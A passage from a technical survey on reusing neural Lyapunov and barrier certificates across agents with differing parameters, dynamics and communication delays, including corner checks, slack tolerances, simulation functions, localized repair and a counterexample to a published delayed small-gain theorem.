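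Zhou and colleagues exclude such bumps in their Theorem 5 by requiring each Vᵢ to be convex, which means that its value at an average of points is at most the average of its values. Let χ = Σ λₖχₖ be a parameter vector inside the polytope. The next state is xᵢ⁺(χ) = Σ λₖxᵢ⁺(χₖ), and convexity gives

Vᵢ(xᵢ⁺(χ)) ≤ Σ λₖVᵢ(xᵢ⁺(χₖ)) ≤ Σ γᵢⱼVⱼ(xⱼ) + ψ|dᵢ|,

where the last sum is over j = i and all neighbours. The second step uses the verified inequality at each corner. The row-sum theorem then applies as before.

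The theorem assumes that Vᵢ is convex, but when the gains are shared, convex sublevel sets are enough. The right-hand side is then the same number r at every corner, so the next states at the corners all lie in the set where Vᵢ ≤ r. If that set is convex, it also contains every next state between them. The function √|x|, for example, is not convex but has convex sublevel sets.

Zhou and colleagues suggest using an input-convex neural network to obtain a convex certificate. Such a network uses only non-negative weights on the outputs of earlier layers and convex, non-decreasing activations such as ReLU. The original inputs may enter any layer with weights of either sign. A convex certificate can certify only a convex set of starting states, so it may miss part of a non-convex region from which the agent converges.

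A smooth certificate V that is not convex can still work if the time step is short. If the next states at two corners are a distance r apart and C bounds the second derivative of V, then V between those states exceeds the weighted average of its values at them by at most C·r²/8. If the accelerations at the corners differ by 1 m/s² and the step is 0.1 seconds, r is 0.1 m/s. With C = 2, a slack of 0.0025 at both corners is then enough. A ReLU certificate has kinks, so V can exceed the average by as much as L_V·r/2, where L_V is its Lipschitz constant. For L_V = 2 and the same r, that is 0.1.

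### What the corners must share

All corners must use the same certificate. Consider an agent with two state variables whose next state is (0.4x₁ + 2x₂, 0.4x₂) at one corner and (0.4x₁, 2x₁ + 0.4x₂) at the other. Both versions converge, and each has its own certificate, but halfway between them the next state is (0.4x₁ + x₂, x₁ + 0.4x₂), and an error starting at (1, 1) grows by 40 per cent per step.

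The agents must also share the same controller. Let x⁺ = x + χu, with u = −1.5x at χ = 1 and u = −0.5x at χ = 3. At both corners, x⁺ = −0.5x. At χ = 2, the average of the two controllers is u = −x, which gives x⁺ = −x, so the error never shrinks. If all agents use u = −0.5x, the error at least halves at every step for every χ from 1 to 3.

Theorem 5 also requires the same gains at every corner, which is essential under the matrix test. For example, suppose one corner has ẋ₁ = −x₁ + 4x₂ and ẋ₂ = −x₂, and another has the two agents' roles reversed. Each passes the test with Vᵢ = |xᵢ| and its own gains, but the system halfway between them is an unstable loop with couplings of 2. The row-sum rule allows the gains to differ between corners if the Vᵢ are fully convex, because when each row sums to at most 1 − ε at every corner, the weighted average of the gains also satisfies that bound.

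Finally, the corners must have the same target state, as in the example of the lead truck's speed. Similarly, a hovering drone needs a thrust equal to its weight, but a shared controller produces one thrust at the target, which is right for only one mass. If the controller multiplies a commanded acceleration by each drone's known mass, the mass cancels out of the equation for vertical motion.

Both works also assume that the dynamics are affine in the control input, which Zhang and colleagues list as a limitation. Neither proof needs this assumption, because once the controller is fixed, only the dependence of the dynamics on the parameters has to be affine.

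### Counting the corners

If each of p parameters has its own range, the polytope is a box with 2ᵖ corners. Fully verifying the ten-vehicle platoon took about 14 seconds per vehicle, which gives a rough idea of the time needed for one kind of agent.

| Parameters | Corners | Time at 14 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 28 seconds |
| 2 | 4 | 56 seconds |
| 5 | 32 | 7.5 minutes |
| 10 | 1,024 | 4 hours |
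| 20 | 1,048,576 | 170 days |

A simplex, the generalisation of a triangle, has only 11 corners in ten dimensions, but it must enclose the box. If it shares the box's lowest corner and its edges from there run along the axes, it must extend ten times as far as the box along each of them. The certificate would then have to work for agents with very unrealistic parameters.

The number of corners to check need not grow with the number of agents. Theorem 5 describes the whole network with one parameter vector. For 50 vehicles with two parameters each, this vector would have 100 entries and its box about 10³⁰ corners. But the row-sum inequality for a vehicle contains only that vehicle's next state, so it involves only that vehicle's two parameters. Four corners are therefore enough for each kind of row-sum inequality, and the platoon may contain any mix of vehicles whose parameters lie within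 the range. The barrier function for vehicle spacing involves the accelerations of two vehicles, so its inequality has four parameters and 16 corners.

The choice of polytope also matters. In the microgrid model of Zhou and colleagues, an inverter has a time constant τ and a droop gain η, which sets how strongly its frequency responds to power. These parameters enter the frequency equation only as 1/τ and η/τ. For τ from 0.5 to 1 and η from 1 to 2, the two coefficients fill a trapezoid with corners (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 2) and (2, 4). The smallest box around the trapezoid also has four corners, but two of them represent droop gains of 0.5 and 4, which are outside the range.

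The verifier can treat parameters that do not enter the dynamics affinely as extra inputs and split their ranges along with those of the states. A platoon query with five inputs grows to seven if two parameters are uncertain, but the method requires neither affine dynamics nor a convex certificate.

### Fitting only the last layer

Mass and delay may be unknown, and the dynamics model may be a neural network without physical parameters. Zhou and colleagues use the weights of the network's last layer as the parameters because the predicted next state is affine in them. Their procedure has five steps.

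1. Keep the earlier layers of the model fixed and fit the last layer to data from each system, which gives one weight vector χ per system.
2. Compute the convex hull of these vectors and find its corners.
3. Verify the local inequalities at each corner, and discard the corners that fail.
4. Describe the hull of the remaining corners by linear inequalities, Hχ ≤ h.
5. For a new system, fit χ and test whether Hχ ≤ h. If so, accept it without running the verifier. Otherwise, verify it separately and, if it passes, add it to the hull.

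The linear test takes almost no time, but it will rarely accept a new system. A model with 64 units in its last hidden layer and two state variables has 128 last-layer weights, not counting biases. The hull of 20 vehicles has at most 19 dimensions, so a new vehicle's weights would have to satisfy 109 equations exactly, which weights fitted to noisy data practically never do. With more than 128 vehicles, the hull can have full dimension, but it can then have far too many faces to compute. The method becomes practical if one fits only a few coefficients, such as 1/m and 1/τ.

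Passing the linear test also verifies only the fitted model. If the corners pass with a margin δ for model error, every system in the hull has that margin too. The certificate then covers the real vehicle if the vehicle's next state never differs from the fitted model's prediction by more than δ/L_V, the same Lipschitz bound as for learned dynamics models. Establishing this bound requires measurements on the new vehicle, so accepting the vehicle takes more work than the linear test alone.

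If retraining changes the certificate after a new corner is added to the hull, the verifier must also recheck all the old corners, because the proof requires one certificate for all of them.

### Tolerance from slack

Suppose the verifier proves an agent's inequality with slack s, and another agent's next state differs by at most e under the same conditions. As with the margin for model error, the inequality still holds if

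e ≤ s/L_V.

If s = 0.05, L_V = 2 and the time step is 0.1 seconds, the next speed may differ by up to 0.025 m/s, which means the acceleration may differ by up to 0.25 m/s². If the verified vehicle brakes at up to 5 m/s², a second vehicle with the same braking force may brake up to 5 per cent more weakly or strongly, so it may be up to 5.3 per cent heavier or 4.8 per cent lighter.

The tolerance depends on V only through the ratio of the slack to the Lipschitz constant L_V. Halving V halves both, so it leaves the tolerance unchanged. To increase the tolerance, training must make V flatter without slowing its decrease.

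A constant slack is impossible at the target, for the same reason as a constant margin for model error. But the effect of a different mass also vanishes there, because the commanded acceleration is zero. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, allow for such cases with a bound on the disturbance, ε(x), that depends on the state. For a disturbance that enters the dynamics through a matrix G, they require

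∇V(x)·f(x, π(x)) + |∇V(x)·G|·ε(x) ≤ −ω(x),

where ω is positive away from the target. The second term uses the slope of V at x rather than its steepest slope anywhere. They require the inequality only outside a small ball around the target, so they prove that the state ends up near the target and stays there. They tested the method on six single systems, including a cart with a pole and a planar quadrotor.

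### Training for a larger tolerance

Wang, Wu and Singh (2026), in *Formal Synthesis of Certifiably Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Certificates*, train one function V to prove that an agent reaches a goal region and avoids an unsafe one. V is at most 1 on the starting states, above 1 on the unsafe states, and falls by at least a fixed amount per step until the agent reaches the goal. In the robust version, V must fall by this amount for every next state within δ of the predicted one in each coordinate. The conditions do not apply inside the goal region, so a constant slack is possible.

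They compared ordinary training with three alternatives. One caps the Lipschitz constant of V, using the product of the norms of the layers' weight matrices as an upper bound. Another requires an extra decrease of L_V·δ at every training sample. The third searches for the worst next state within δ and trains on it. They used counterexample-guided training with the verifier Marabou for each model, with a limit of 12 hours. The systems were a pendulum with two state variables and a docking spacecraft with four. The table gives the δ that the verifier could prove, averaged over five runs.

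| Training | Pendulum | Docking |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0042 | 0.0086 |
| Capped Lipschitz constant | 0.0072 | 0.0163 |
| Extra decrease | 0.0062 | 0.0154 |
| Worst-case search | 0.0081 | 0.0124 |

The cap raised the tolerance by a factor of 1.7 for the pendulum and 1.9 for docking. The improvement of up to 4.6 times reported in the abstract comes from a separate comparison of 0.0015 with 0.0084 for the pendulum. In the five runs, ordinary training did much better than 0.0015.

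These tolerances come from searching for the largest δ that Marabou could verify, and they are much larger than those given by the formula s/L_V. The pendulum model was trained for a slack of 0.005 and a Lipschitz cap of 3. Measuring δ per coordinate multiplies the cap by √2, so the formula guarantees a tolerance of 0.0012, a seventh of the 0.0084 that Marabou verified. For docking, the formula gives 0.005, while Marabou verified 0.0172. The formula gives smaller tolerances because it applies one bound on the slope of V everywhere.

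The formula also does not apply to the certificates as Wang and colleagues define them, because V has no finite Lipschitz constant. Their definition replaces the network's output with −10 in the goal region and 1.2 in the unsafe region, so V jumps at the edges of these regions. If the predicted next state is just inside the goal, where V = −10, a tiny perturbation can move it just outside, where V may be higher than before the step. The direct search avoids this problem if its query includes the jumps.

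At the largest proven δ, the guaranteed decrease is 10⁻⁶ per step. Lowering V by 1 could therefore take a million steps, or about 14 hours for the pendulum. The guaranteed decrease is faster for a smaller δ.

To use such a tolerance for a different mass, one must convert it into a permitted change in 1/m. In the pendulum equations, a torque of 0.05, where the maximum is 1, changes the angular velocity by 0.4 rad/s in one step. A tolerance of 0.0084 then allows 1/m to change by 2.1 per cent. At full torque it allows only 0.1 per cent, so the permitted range of masses depends on the largest torque the controller uses.

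Simulations with random noise would not have shown the differences between the models, because every model succeeded in every run at a noise level of 0.05. When Wang and colleagues instead chose perturbations of up to 0.03 to raise V as much as possible, the ordinary docking model succeeded in 41 per cent of runs and the model with the capped Lipschitz constant succeeded in all of them.

### Which method covers more

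For the simplified follower, corner checks cover a much wider range of parameters than slack does. If θ is the share of the commanded speed difference that a vehicle achieves, then x⁺ = (1 − 0.1θ)x, and the condition to verify is |x⁺| ≤ 0.95|x|. At θ = 1 the slack is 0.05|x|. Changing θ moves the next state by 0.1·|θ − 1|·|x|, so the slack covers every θ from 0.5 to 1.5. Corner checks pass at 0.5 and 19.5, so they cover every θ between those values. The slack calculation is more conservative because it assumes that every change in θ is harmful, although increasing θ up to 10 makes this follower converge faster.

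| | Corner checks | Slack |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | affine in the parameters | any, if the change in the next state has a known bound |
| Certificate | convex level sets in discrete time | known Lipschitz constant |
| Checks for p parameters | 2ᵖ for a box | one |
| Range in the example | 0.5 to 19.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 |

The two methods also work together. Corner checks can cover large, known differences such as mass, while slack at the corners covers small, unknown ones such as tyre wear.

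Corner checks can be too strict as well, because a shared certificate proves stability even if the parameters change at every step. *Data-Driven LQR with Uncertainty Refinement and Domain Randomization* gives an example with two state variables:

x₁⁺ = 0.4x₁ + (1 − η)x₂

x₂⁺ = ηx₁ + 0.4x₂

The errors decay for any fixed η between 0 and 1. But they can grow by 30 per cent every two steps if η alternates between 0 and 1, so no shared certificate exists for the whole range. *Data-Driven LQR with Uncertainty Refinement and Domain Randomization* (2026) therefore splits the range into cells with separate certificates. Two cells are enough here, with V = x₁² + 2x₂² for η up to 0.5 and V = 2x₁² + x₂² for η above 0.5.

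Cells are harder to use in a network because each agent's inequality contains its neighbours' certificates. If each agent has two cells, an agent with two neighbours requires checks on eight combinations of cells, each with its own corners. The parameters must also stay in their cells while the network runs.

None of these works used either method to verify a network whose agents differ in their parameters. Zhou and colleagues tested exact reuse and the addition of agents, but not Theorem 5 or the last-layer procedure. They describe their certificates as ordinary ReLU networks, which need not be convex. Zhang and colleagues trained one certificate for five microgrids with separate coefficients. In simulation, the controllers earned a reward of 2,027, compared with 1,431 for a conventional droop controller, but the certificate was not verified.

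## Transfer between agents with different dynamics

An engineer may have a barrier function designed for a point-mass model and want to use it for a quadrotor with twelve state variables. The two systems differ in their states and equations, not just in their parameter values, so neither corner checks nor slack applies directly. Reusing the certificate requires an argument that relates the states of the source system, where the certificate holds, to those of the target system, where it is needed.

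### Simulation functions and interfaces

A simulation function measures how far apart two systems are. Bousias, Stamouli and colleagues (2026), in *On transferring safety certificates across dynamical systems*, use one to move a barrier function from a simple model to a complex system. Let x₁ be the state of the source and x₂ that of the target, and let y₁ and y₂ be the outputs that matter for safety, such as positions. The simulation function E(x₁, x₂) is never negative, and the method has three ingredients:

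1. An output bound, |y₁ − y₂| ≤ γ(E), where γ is increasing and γ(0) = 0.
2. An interface, which computes an input for the source from both states and the target's input, so that the source imitates the target. Interfaces can also run the other way and turn the source's input into one for the target.
3. A decay inequality, Ė ≤ −α(E), which must hold for every input of the target while the interface links the two systems.

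As an example, let the source be a follower that sets its speed directly, so its spacing obeys ṡ₁ = u₁. The target responds less cleanly:

ṡ₂ = u₂ + z and ż = −3z,

where z is a speed error that remains after a manoeuvre and then fades. Take E = |s₂ − s₁| + |z| and the interface u₁ = u₂ + 3(s₂ − s₁). The spacing difference then grows at a rate of at most |z| − 3|s₂ − s₁|, while |z| shrinks at the rate 3|z|. Adding the two gives Ė ≤ −2E.

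Since E never rises, the two spacings never differ by more than the initial value of E. If E starts at 2 m and the source keeps a spacing of at least 7 m, the target keeps at least 5 m. This fixed margin is simple but overly conservative, because it stays at 2 m after the mismatch has faded.

### How far the safe set must shrink

Bousias and colleagues use a margin that depends on the current mismatch. For each target state, they take the source state that minimizes E. Let b₁ be the source's barrier at that state and e the minimum value of E. The target's barrier is b₂ = b₁ − φ(e), where φ is an increasing function with φ(0) = 0.

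In the linear case, suppose that the source's controller guarantees ḃ₁ ≥ −c_b·b₁, that the mismatch fades at least as fast as ė ≤ −c·e, and that the difference in motion between the systems lowers ḃ₁ by at most r·e. With φ(e) = m·e,

ḃ₂ ≥ −c_b·b₁ − r·e + m·c·e = −c_b·b₂ + [m(c − c_b) − r]·e.

If m ≥ r/(c − c_b), the bracket is not negative, and b₂ satisfies the barrier condition.

For the follower, the closest source state has the same spacing, so e = |z|. Let b₁ = s − 5 and let the controller keep u ≥ −(s − 5), so c_b = 1. The error decays at rate c = 3 and lowers ḃ₁ by at most |z|, so r = 1 and m = 0.5. The safe set shrinks from s ≥ 5 to s ≥ 5 + 0.5|z|. With z = −2, the follower must start with a spacing of at least 6 m.

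This margin is exact. If the controller uses u = −(s − 5) and the spacing starts at 6 m, the spacing exceeds 5 m by e⁻³ᵗ m and so never falls to 5 m. If the spacing starts at 5.9 m, it falls below 5 m after 1.15 seconds.

The formula also requires c > c_b, so the mismatch must fade faster than the controller may approach the boundary. If z faded at the rate 0.5, this controller would eventually violate the limit from any starting distance. A more cautious controller with c_b = 0.25 would be safe with m = 4, a margin of 8 metres for the same z.

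### When the target cannot follow the source

The proof by Bousias and colleagues assumes that every input satisfies the source's barrier inequality, but a barrier function guarantees only that some input does. The proof must therefore also show that the target has an input that the interface turns into a safe input for the source.

Their quadrotor example fails this test. The source is a point mass that can accelerate in any direction, while a quadrotor can thrust only along its own axis and must tilt before it can brake horizontally. The barrier is b = ḣ + kh, where h is the squared distance to the obstacle's centre minus the squared radius. Suppose k = 1.5 and a level quadrotor is 3 m from the centre of an obstacle of radius 1 m, at the same height, and flying straight towards it at 2 m/s. Then h = 8 and ḣ = −12, so b = 0, which is the edge of the safe set. Thrust acts vertically and torque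 has not yet tilted the vehicle, so ḃ = −10 whatever the inputs are, and the quadrotor immediately leaves the supposedly safe set.

The example also does not test the margin. The closest source state has the same position and velocity as the quadrotor, so E is zero and the safe set does not shrink. The extra clearance in the simulation comes from enlarged obstacle radii. A safety filter changed the planned inputs as little as the barrier condition allowed, and the quadrotor avoided obstacles that its planned path would have hit.

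With the missing condition added, a simulation function replaces the search for a new barrier with a proof about the pair of systems. This can take much less work, but it still requires verification on the target. E and the interface are difficult to find by hand for complex systems. Bousias and colleagues want to learn both from data, and *Transfer Learning for Control Systems via Neural Simulation Relations* (2024) uses this approach to transfer controllers.

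### Retraining the barrier or the controller

When the target's equations are unknown, one can sample its behavior instead. In *Transfer Learning for Barrier Certificates*, Nadali, Trivedi and Zamani (2023) keep the controller and train a new barrier B, which in their convention is at most 0 on the safe side. They train a second network to distinguish the new barrier's values from the old one's, and they train B to resemble the old barrier. They accept B if the barrier conditions hold on a grid with a margin η of at least L·ε, where L is the Lipschitz constant of B and ε is the largest distance from any state to its nearest grid point.

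The researchers started with a controller for an inverted pendulum with mass and length 1. Adapting it to a pendulum with both values 5 per cent higher took 7 minutes of training, and a 20 per cent increase took 25 to 30 minutes. An earlier method that trains from scratch took about 50 minutes. With a 50 per cent increase, training did not converge, which the researchers attribute to the old controller being unsuited to the new pendulum.

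The reported margin is too small for the decrease condition. For one target, L = 1.9, ε = 0.001 and η = 0.002. The decrease condition compares B at the current and next states, and both change between grid points. If the next state varies about as fast as the current one, the margin must be about 0.004. The reported margin also does not account for the error from estimating L from samples.

A learned inverse dynamics model changes the controller instead. Christiano, Shah and colleagues (2016), in *Transfer from Simulation to Real World through Learning Deep Inverse Dynamics Model*, compute the next state a simulated controller would reach, then use a neural network to choose the real robot's action that best reaches it. Their method has no safety guarantee. Nadali, Trivedi and Zamani (2024) add one in *Transfer of Safety Controllers Through Learning Deep Inverse Dynamics Model*. Their learned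 interface from source to target is a controller k̂, trained so that the target's next state, f̂(x, k̂(x)), is close to the source's next state, f(x, k(x)).

As with the learned dynamics models earlier, the largest difference ê on a grid of cell width ε bounds the difference between the two next states everywhere, here by ê + Lε/2, where L adds up the Lipschitz constants of the two closed loops. If B falls by at least η at every step of the source, it does not rise on the target as long as

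L_B·(ê + Lε/2) ≤ η.

Training continues until this holds, and the method keeps the barrier B unchanged. The target was the pendulum with mass and length 1.5, for which retraining the barrier had failed. With L_B = 2 and η = 0.07637, the next states may differ by up to 0.038.

Both works start from a flawed certificate, which requires B to fall by a fixed amount at every state of a bounded box that trajectories never leave. In the pendulum example, B varies by at most 3.14 over the box, and no function with that range can fall by the required 0.07637 more than 41 times in a row, or for longer than 0.41 seconds.

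A weaker condition fixes the argument, namely that whenever B(x) ≤ 0, the source's next state satisfies B ≤ −η. The inequality above then gives B ≤ 0 for the target's next state, which is enough for safety. The state changes little in a step of 0.01 seconds, so η would be small and the imitation would have to be precise.

Both methods run the target, or a simulator of it, from every grid state. They reuse earlier training or the function B, but the target must still be verified.

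### One barrier for every obstacle

Bhave and Khound address a different case, in which the vehicle stays the same but the obstacles move. Their barrier h depends only on coordinates z relative to one obstacle, such as distance and approach speed. The controller evaluates h separately for each obstacle on the map.

This works only if the relative coordinates contain enough information. A planar aircraft approaching an obstacle from below can brake only by cutting thrust and letting gravity slow it, while one approaching from above can brake with its engines. If z omits the direction to the obstacle, two states with the same z can have very different braking ability.

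Coordinates close exactly if z and the input u determine ż. The relative coordinates then act as a source model that the vehicle follows with zero mismatch. Under generalized closure, ż may also depend on a residual ξ, provided that z determines the range of possible values of ξ. The barrier must satisfy

min over ξ of { max over u of ∇h(z)·F(z, u, ξ) } + γh(z) ≥ 0

near the boundary of the safe set, where F gives ż and γ is a positive constant. The minimum is outside the maximum because the vehicle knows its full state, and so ξ, when it chooses u. The barrier must also be negative inside the obstacle and a safety margin around it.

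If both conditions hold throughout a region of relative coordinates, then by the chain rule, h is a barrier for every obstacle while z stays in that region. The guarantee for a whole map also assumes that a single input satisfies the inequalities for all obstacles at once.

Counting independent quantities can reveal unsuitable coordinates before training. Symmetry alone cannot guarantee closure if z contains fewer independent quantities than the number of state variables plus the number of values that describe an obstacle, minus the number of independent symmetries. For the quadrotor, this threshold is 12 + 4 − 4 = 12, because it has 12 state variables, an obstacle has a three-dimensional centre and a radius, and the dynamics do not change under shifts in three directions or rotation about the vertical. A set of nine plausible coordinates falls below the threshold, but a set of 16 that expresses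 position, velocity and gravity in the quadrotor's own frame contains 12 independent quantities and closes exactly.

Bhave and Khound trained barriers for a point mass, a planar aircraft and a quadrotor. For the first two, they applied bound propagation to small, randomly placed boxes and certified the decrease condition on 99.6 per cent of the boxes for the point mass and 97.2 per cent for the aircraft. For the quadrotor, they tested only individual states. At hover, the barrier with nine coordinates met the condition at 69.6 per cent of the sampled states near the boundary, and the barrier in the quadrotor's own frame met it at 99.1 per cent. These figures estimate coverage and do not prove that the condition holds everywhere.

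The quadrotor then flew 576 simulated runs from rest, half of them on maps that Bhave and Khound had not used during development. It never hit an obstacle, though it sometimes entered the safety margin, by up to 25 cm. These runs also used an uncertified check that simulated each input one or more steps ahead and braked if necessary. Without that check, five of the 576 runs ended in a collision. A hand-designed barrier with the longer version of the check was equally safe from rest, but it accepted only 27 of 288 fast starts as safe, while the learned barrier accepted 48. None of the accepted starts led to a collision.

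If a verifier proved the conditions on the whole region, h would transfer to a new map without another check. No such proof exists yet. A different vehicle has a different F, so the check has to start again.

### Repairing only the part that fails

A certificate can also fail in one region and remain valid elsewhere. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) handles a new obstacle by drawing a box around it and replacing the certificate only inside the box. By default, the box is five times as wide as the obstacle in each dimension.

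The new certificate reuses most of an old one. Let the old certificate be B(x) = wᵀφ(x), where φ(x) is the output of all layers but the last and w holds the last layer's weights. A map T stretches and shifts the new box onto the box where the old certificate was valid. The repaired certificate is

B_new(x) = w_newᵀφ(T(x)),

and only w_new is unknown. At a fixed state and under a fixed controller, every barrier condition is linear in w_new. Lv and colleagues impose the conditions on a grid, with Lipschitz margins for the states between grid points, and solve a linear program. If it has a solution, B_new is valid in the whole box.

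Since the first attempt keeps the controller, it can succeed only if that controller already avoids the obstacle. Otherwise the method adjusts the controller as well, using the remaining violations as a training loss. If that also fails, it retrains the controller and certificate from scratch inside the box.

The last step checks trajectories that cross the edge of the box. Lv and colleagues require the certificate to keep decreasing across the edge, which is stricter than necessary. If B lies between −4 and −1 just before entry and its decay factor is 0.9, the scaled B_new must be at most −3.6 at every entry state. For safety, it is enough that B_new ≤ 0 at every entry and B ≤ 0 at every exit.

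The experiments covered two small nonlinear systems (B1 and B2), a pendulum, and a car that must climb a hill, adding five obstacles to each in turn. The times include verification.

| System | Full retraining, first obstacle | Repair, first obstacle | Repair, later obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 1,516 s | 68 s | 14–15 s |
| B2 | 1,310 s | 50 s | 11–54 s |
| Mountain car | 1,114 s | 322 s | 28–29 s |
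| Pendulum | timed out | 932 s | 83–86 s |

The linear program alone was enough for 15 of the 20 obstacles. Three needed a change of controller, and the other two, the first obstacle for the car and the first for the pendulum, needed local retraining. Full retraining exceeded its two-hour limit in 17 cases, so the reported average speedup of 17.3 comes from the remaining three, where the factors were 22, 26 and 3.5. After five obstacles, the controllers' reward was 16.2 per cent lower on average.

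The results depend on the choice of box. Repair failed on all four systems when the margin around the obstacle was scaled to 60 per cent, and the linear program alone failed on all four when it was scaled to 140 per cent.

Lv and colleagues recheck every condition inside the box and at its edge, and reuse the proof only outside it, which reduces the computation needed for verification. The linear program would also accept new dynamics f, so it could repair a certificate where an agent's dynamics have changed in a limited region, such as at high speed on worn tyres. They did not test this. The grid limits the method to few dimensions, since 100 points per axis for the five inputs of the earlier platoon query would give 10¹⁰ constraints.

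### Replacing an agent in a coupled network

All the results in this section concern single systems. In a network, replacing an agent also affects its neighbours, because their inequalities were based on the old agent's behaviour.

One way to organise the proof is to run a software model of the old agent, driven by the real neighbours' states, and have the new agent track it. The model's own inequality then still holds, while the neighbours react to the new agent, whose output differs from the model's by at most γ(E). This difference enters their inequalities as a disturbance. Suppose γ(E) = E and the inequality of a neighbour j becomes

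Vⱼ⁺ ≤ 0.6Vⱼ + 0.3Vᵢ + 0.5E,

where Vᵢ is the certificate value of the model. If tracking guarantees only E ≤ 0.1, the extra term is at most 0.05. With ε = 0.1, the row-sum rule then bounds the final certificate values by 0.5, provided the verified regions are large enough, but no longer proves convergence to the target.

If E shrinks when the neighbours settle, one can treat it as another certificate value with its own row of gains. Let

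E⁺ ≤ 0.8E + κVⱼ,

where κ measures how much the neighbour's motion disturbs the tracking. Using 8E in place of E, the neighbour's gains sum to 0.9625, and for κ = 0.02 those of the new row sum to 0.96. The small-gain condition holds, but ε falls from 0.1 to 0.0375, which makes the bound on the effect of other disturbances 2.7 times as large. For κ of 0.04 or more, no rescaling of E alone passes the test.

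The methods above need further changes to supply such a bound. A decay inequality for E must hold for all neighbour states in the verified region. A learned inverse dynamics model needs those states as inputs, which adds dimensions to its grid. Localized repair needs a box in the joint state space of the agent and its neighbours, and its entry and exit checks must also cover the neighbours' motion.

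For generalized closure, a moving neighbour replaces the static obstacle, and the residual includes the neighbour's acceleration. If the agent does not know this acceleration when it chooses its input u, one input must work for every possible acceleration, so the minimum over the acceleration moves inside the maximum over u.

Safety can fail even if the new agent's own certificate is valid. The platoon barrier described earlier assumes that both vehicles brake at up to 5 m/s². Suppose a new vehicle ahead can brake at 8 m/s². If both vehicles are travelling at 20 m/s, the new one can stop in 25 m, while the follower needs 40 m. The unchanged follower must now keep a gap of at least 20 m instead of 5 m.

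## Networks with communication delays

The local checks so far assume that each controller receives its neighbours' current states. But messages take time to arrive, so a follower may react to what the vehicle ahead was doing several steps ago. This delay can destabilise a network whose certificate is valid without delays.

### Why late messages break the proof

Consider two agents that push each other off target. Each controller tries to cancel the push by subtracting the state that its neighbour reports, which arrives s steps late:

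xᵢ(k+1) = 0.5xᵢ(k) + xⱼ(k) − xⱼ(k−s)

Without a delay, the last two terms cancel and each error halves at every step. With s = 1, the correction comes one step late, and the two errors grow by 28 per cent per step when they have opposite signs.

The row-sum inequality fails here because its right side contains only current certificate values. If both agents are at their targets now but xⱼ was 1 one step earlier, the right side is zero while the next error is −1. A local check must therefore include past states. Zhou and colleagues (2026) include the states of the agent and its neighbours at the current step and the previous τ steps, where τ is the longest delay. For a follower that reacts to one vehicle, this increases the number of inputs in the earlier query from five to nine when τ = 1 and to 25 when τ = 5.

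In *Small-gain results for discrete-time networks of systems with delay* (2011), Gielen, Lazar and Teel proved that if a network passes a maximum-form small-gain test without delays, delays between its agents cannot destabilise it. Their proof replaces each delay with a chain of relays, artificial agents that store a state for one step and then pass it on. Each relay has a gain of 1, so adding relays does not change the product of the gains around any loop.

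Their theorem requires each neighbour's state to enter an agent's equation with a single delay. In the pair above, the neighbour's state enters twice, once with its current value and once with a delayed value. The same happens in a platoon, where the rate at which the spacing changes depends on the current speed of the vehicle ahead, while the controller uses a delayed value of that speed.

Other conditions also hold for delays of any length. *Scalability in nonlinear network systems affected by delays and disturbances* gives such conditions for networks of nonlinear agents that differ from one another. Montazeri and Siami (2025), in *Delay-Independent Safe Control with Neural Networks*, derive them for neural controllers whose output lies between two linear functions near the target. Their conditions rely on positivity, meaning that states that start non-negative stay non-negative. In a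 positive linear system, a delay can slow convergence but not prevent it. The example above includes a subtraction that violates positivity, so this approach does not cover it.

### The Razumikhin condition

The Krasovskii method, a classical method for delayed systems, uses a Lyapunov function of the current state and all delayed states. According to *On Lyapunov theory for delay difference inclusions*, such a function exists if and only if the system is globally asymptotically stable. But because the function takes the whole history as input, training and checking it requires a lot of computation.

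Razumikhin's method uses a function V of the current state alone. Past states can make V increase, so V might not decrease at every moment. The method requires V to decrease only when its past values are at most p times its current value, for some p > 1.

For example, let ẋ(t) = −x(t) + 0.5x(t−1), V = |x| and p = 1.5. Whenever |x(t−1)| ≤ 1.5|x(t)|, V falls at a rate of at least 0.25V. At other times V may rise, but it cannot exceed its largest value over the previous unit of time, because the condition holds when V reaches that value, and V then falls.

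This argument works only in continuous time. In discrete time, V can jump above its earlier maximum in a single step, as in the maximum-form rule, so a discrete version must also limit the jump.

### A counterexample to the printed theorem

Theorem 4.1 of Zhou and colleagues combines Razumikhin's idea with the row-sum rule. It keeps that rule's bounds on the functions Vᵢ and on the gains, but changes the decrease condition to

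if Vⱼ(xⱼ(k−s)) ≤ p·Vᵢ(xᵢ(k)) for j = i, all neighbours j and s = 1, …, τ,

then Vᵢ(xᵢ(k+1)) ≤ Σ γᵢⱼVⱼ(xⱼ(k)) + ψ|dᵢ(k)|, summed over j = i and all neighbours j.

The theorem concludes that the network has scalable ISS. This is false, because nothing limits an agent's next value when the "if" part fails. Take two agents with

xᵢ(k+1) = 10·max(0, |xⱼ(k−1)| − 2|xᵢ(k)|)

and Vᵢ = |xᵢ|. If |xⱼ(k−1)| is at most p|xᵢ(k)| with p ≤ 2, the next state is zero, so the inequality holds for any gains. All the theorem's conditions are met. But if both agents start with x(−1) = 1 and x(0) = 0, their states are 10, 0, 100, 0, 1,000 and so on.

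When the "if" part holds at step k, the proof in the paper's appendix bounds the value at step k+1. When it fails, the proof bounds only the value at step k, which is small compared with past values. In the example, the "if" part fails at step 2 and holds at step 3, so the proof bounds the values at steps 2 and 4 but not the value of 100 at step 3. The proof also measures the starting error only at step 0, where it is zero in this example, and so leaves out the earlier state that causes the growth. Neither the proof nor the transfer theorem built on it uses a further assumption that would exclude this example.

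### A condition that closes the gap

A sound condition must bound the next value in every case. For agent i, it is enough that

Vᵢ(xᵢ(k+1)) ≤ (1 − ε)·max Vⱼ(xⱼ(k−s)) + ψ|dᵢ(k)|,

where the maximum is over j = i, all neighbours j and s = 0, …, τ. The counterexample fails this test at step 2, where the largest recent value is 10 and the next value is 100.

To prove that the condition works, let M(k) be the largest certificate value of any agent over the steps k − τ to k, and let D be the largest disturbance. Suppose M(k) exceeds ψD/ε by an amount e. Each new value is then at most ψD/ε + (1 − ε)e. After τ + 1 steps, M covers only new values, so the excess has shrunk by at least the factor 1 − ε. Repeating this gives

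M(k) ≤ (1 − ε)^⌊k/(τ+1)⌋·M(0) + ψD/ε,

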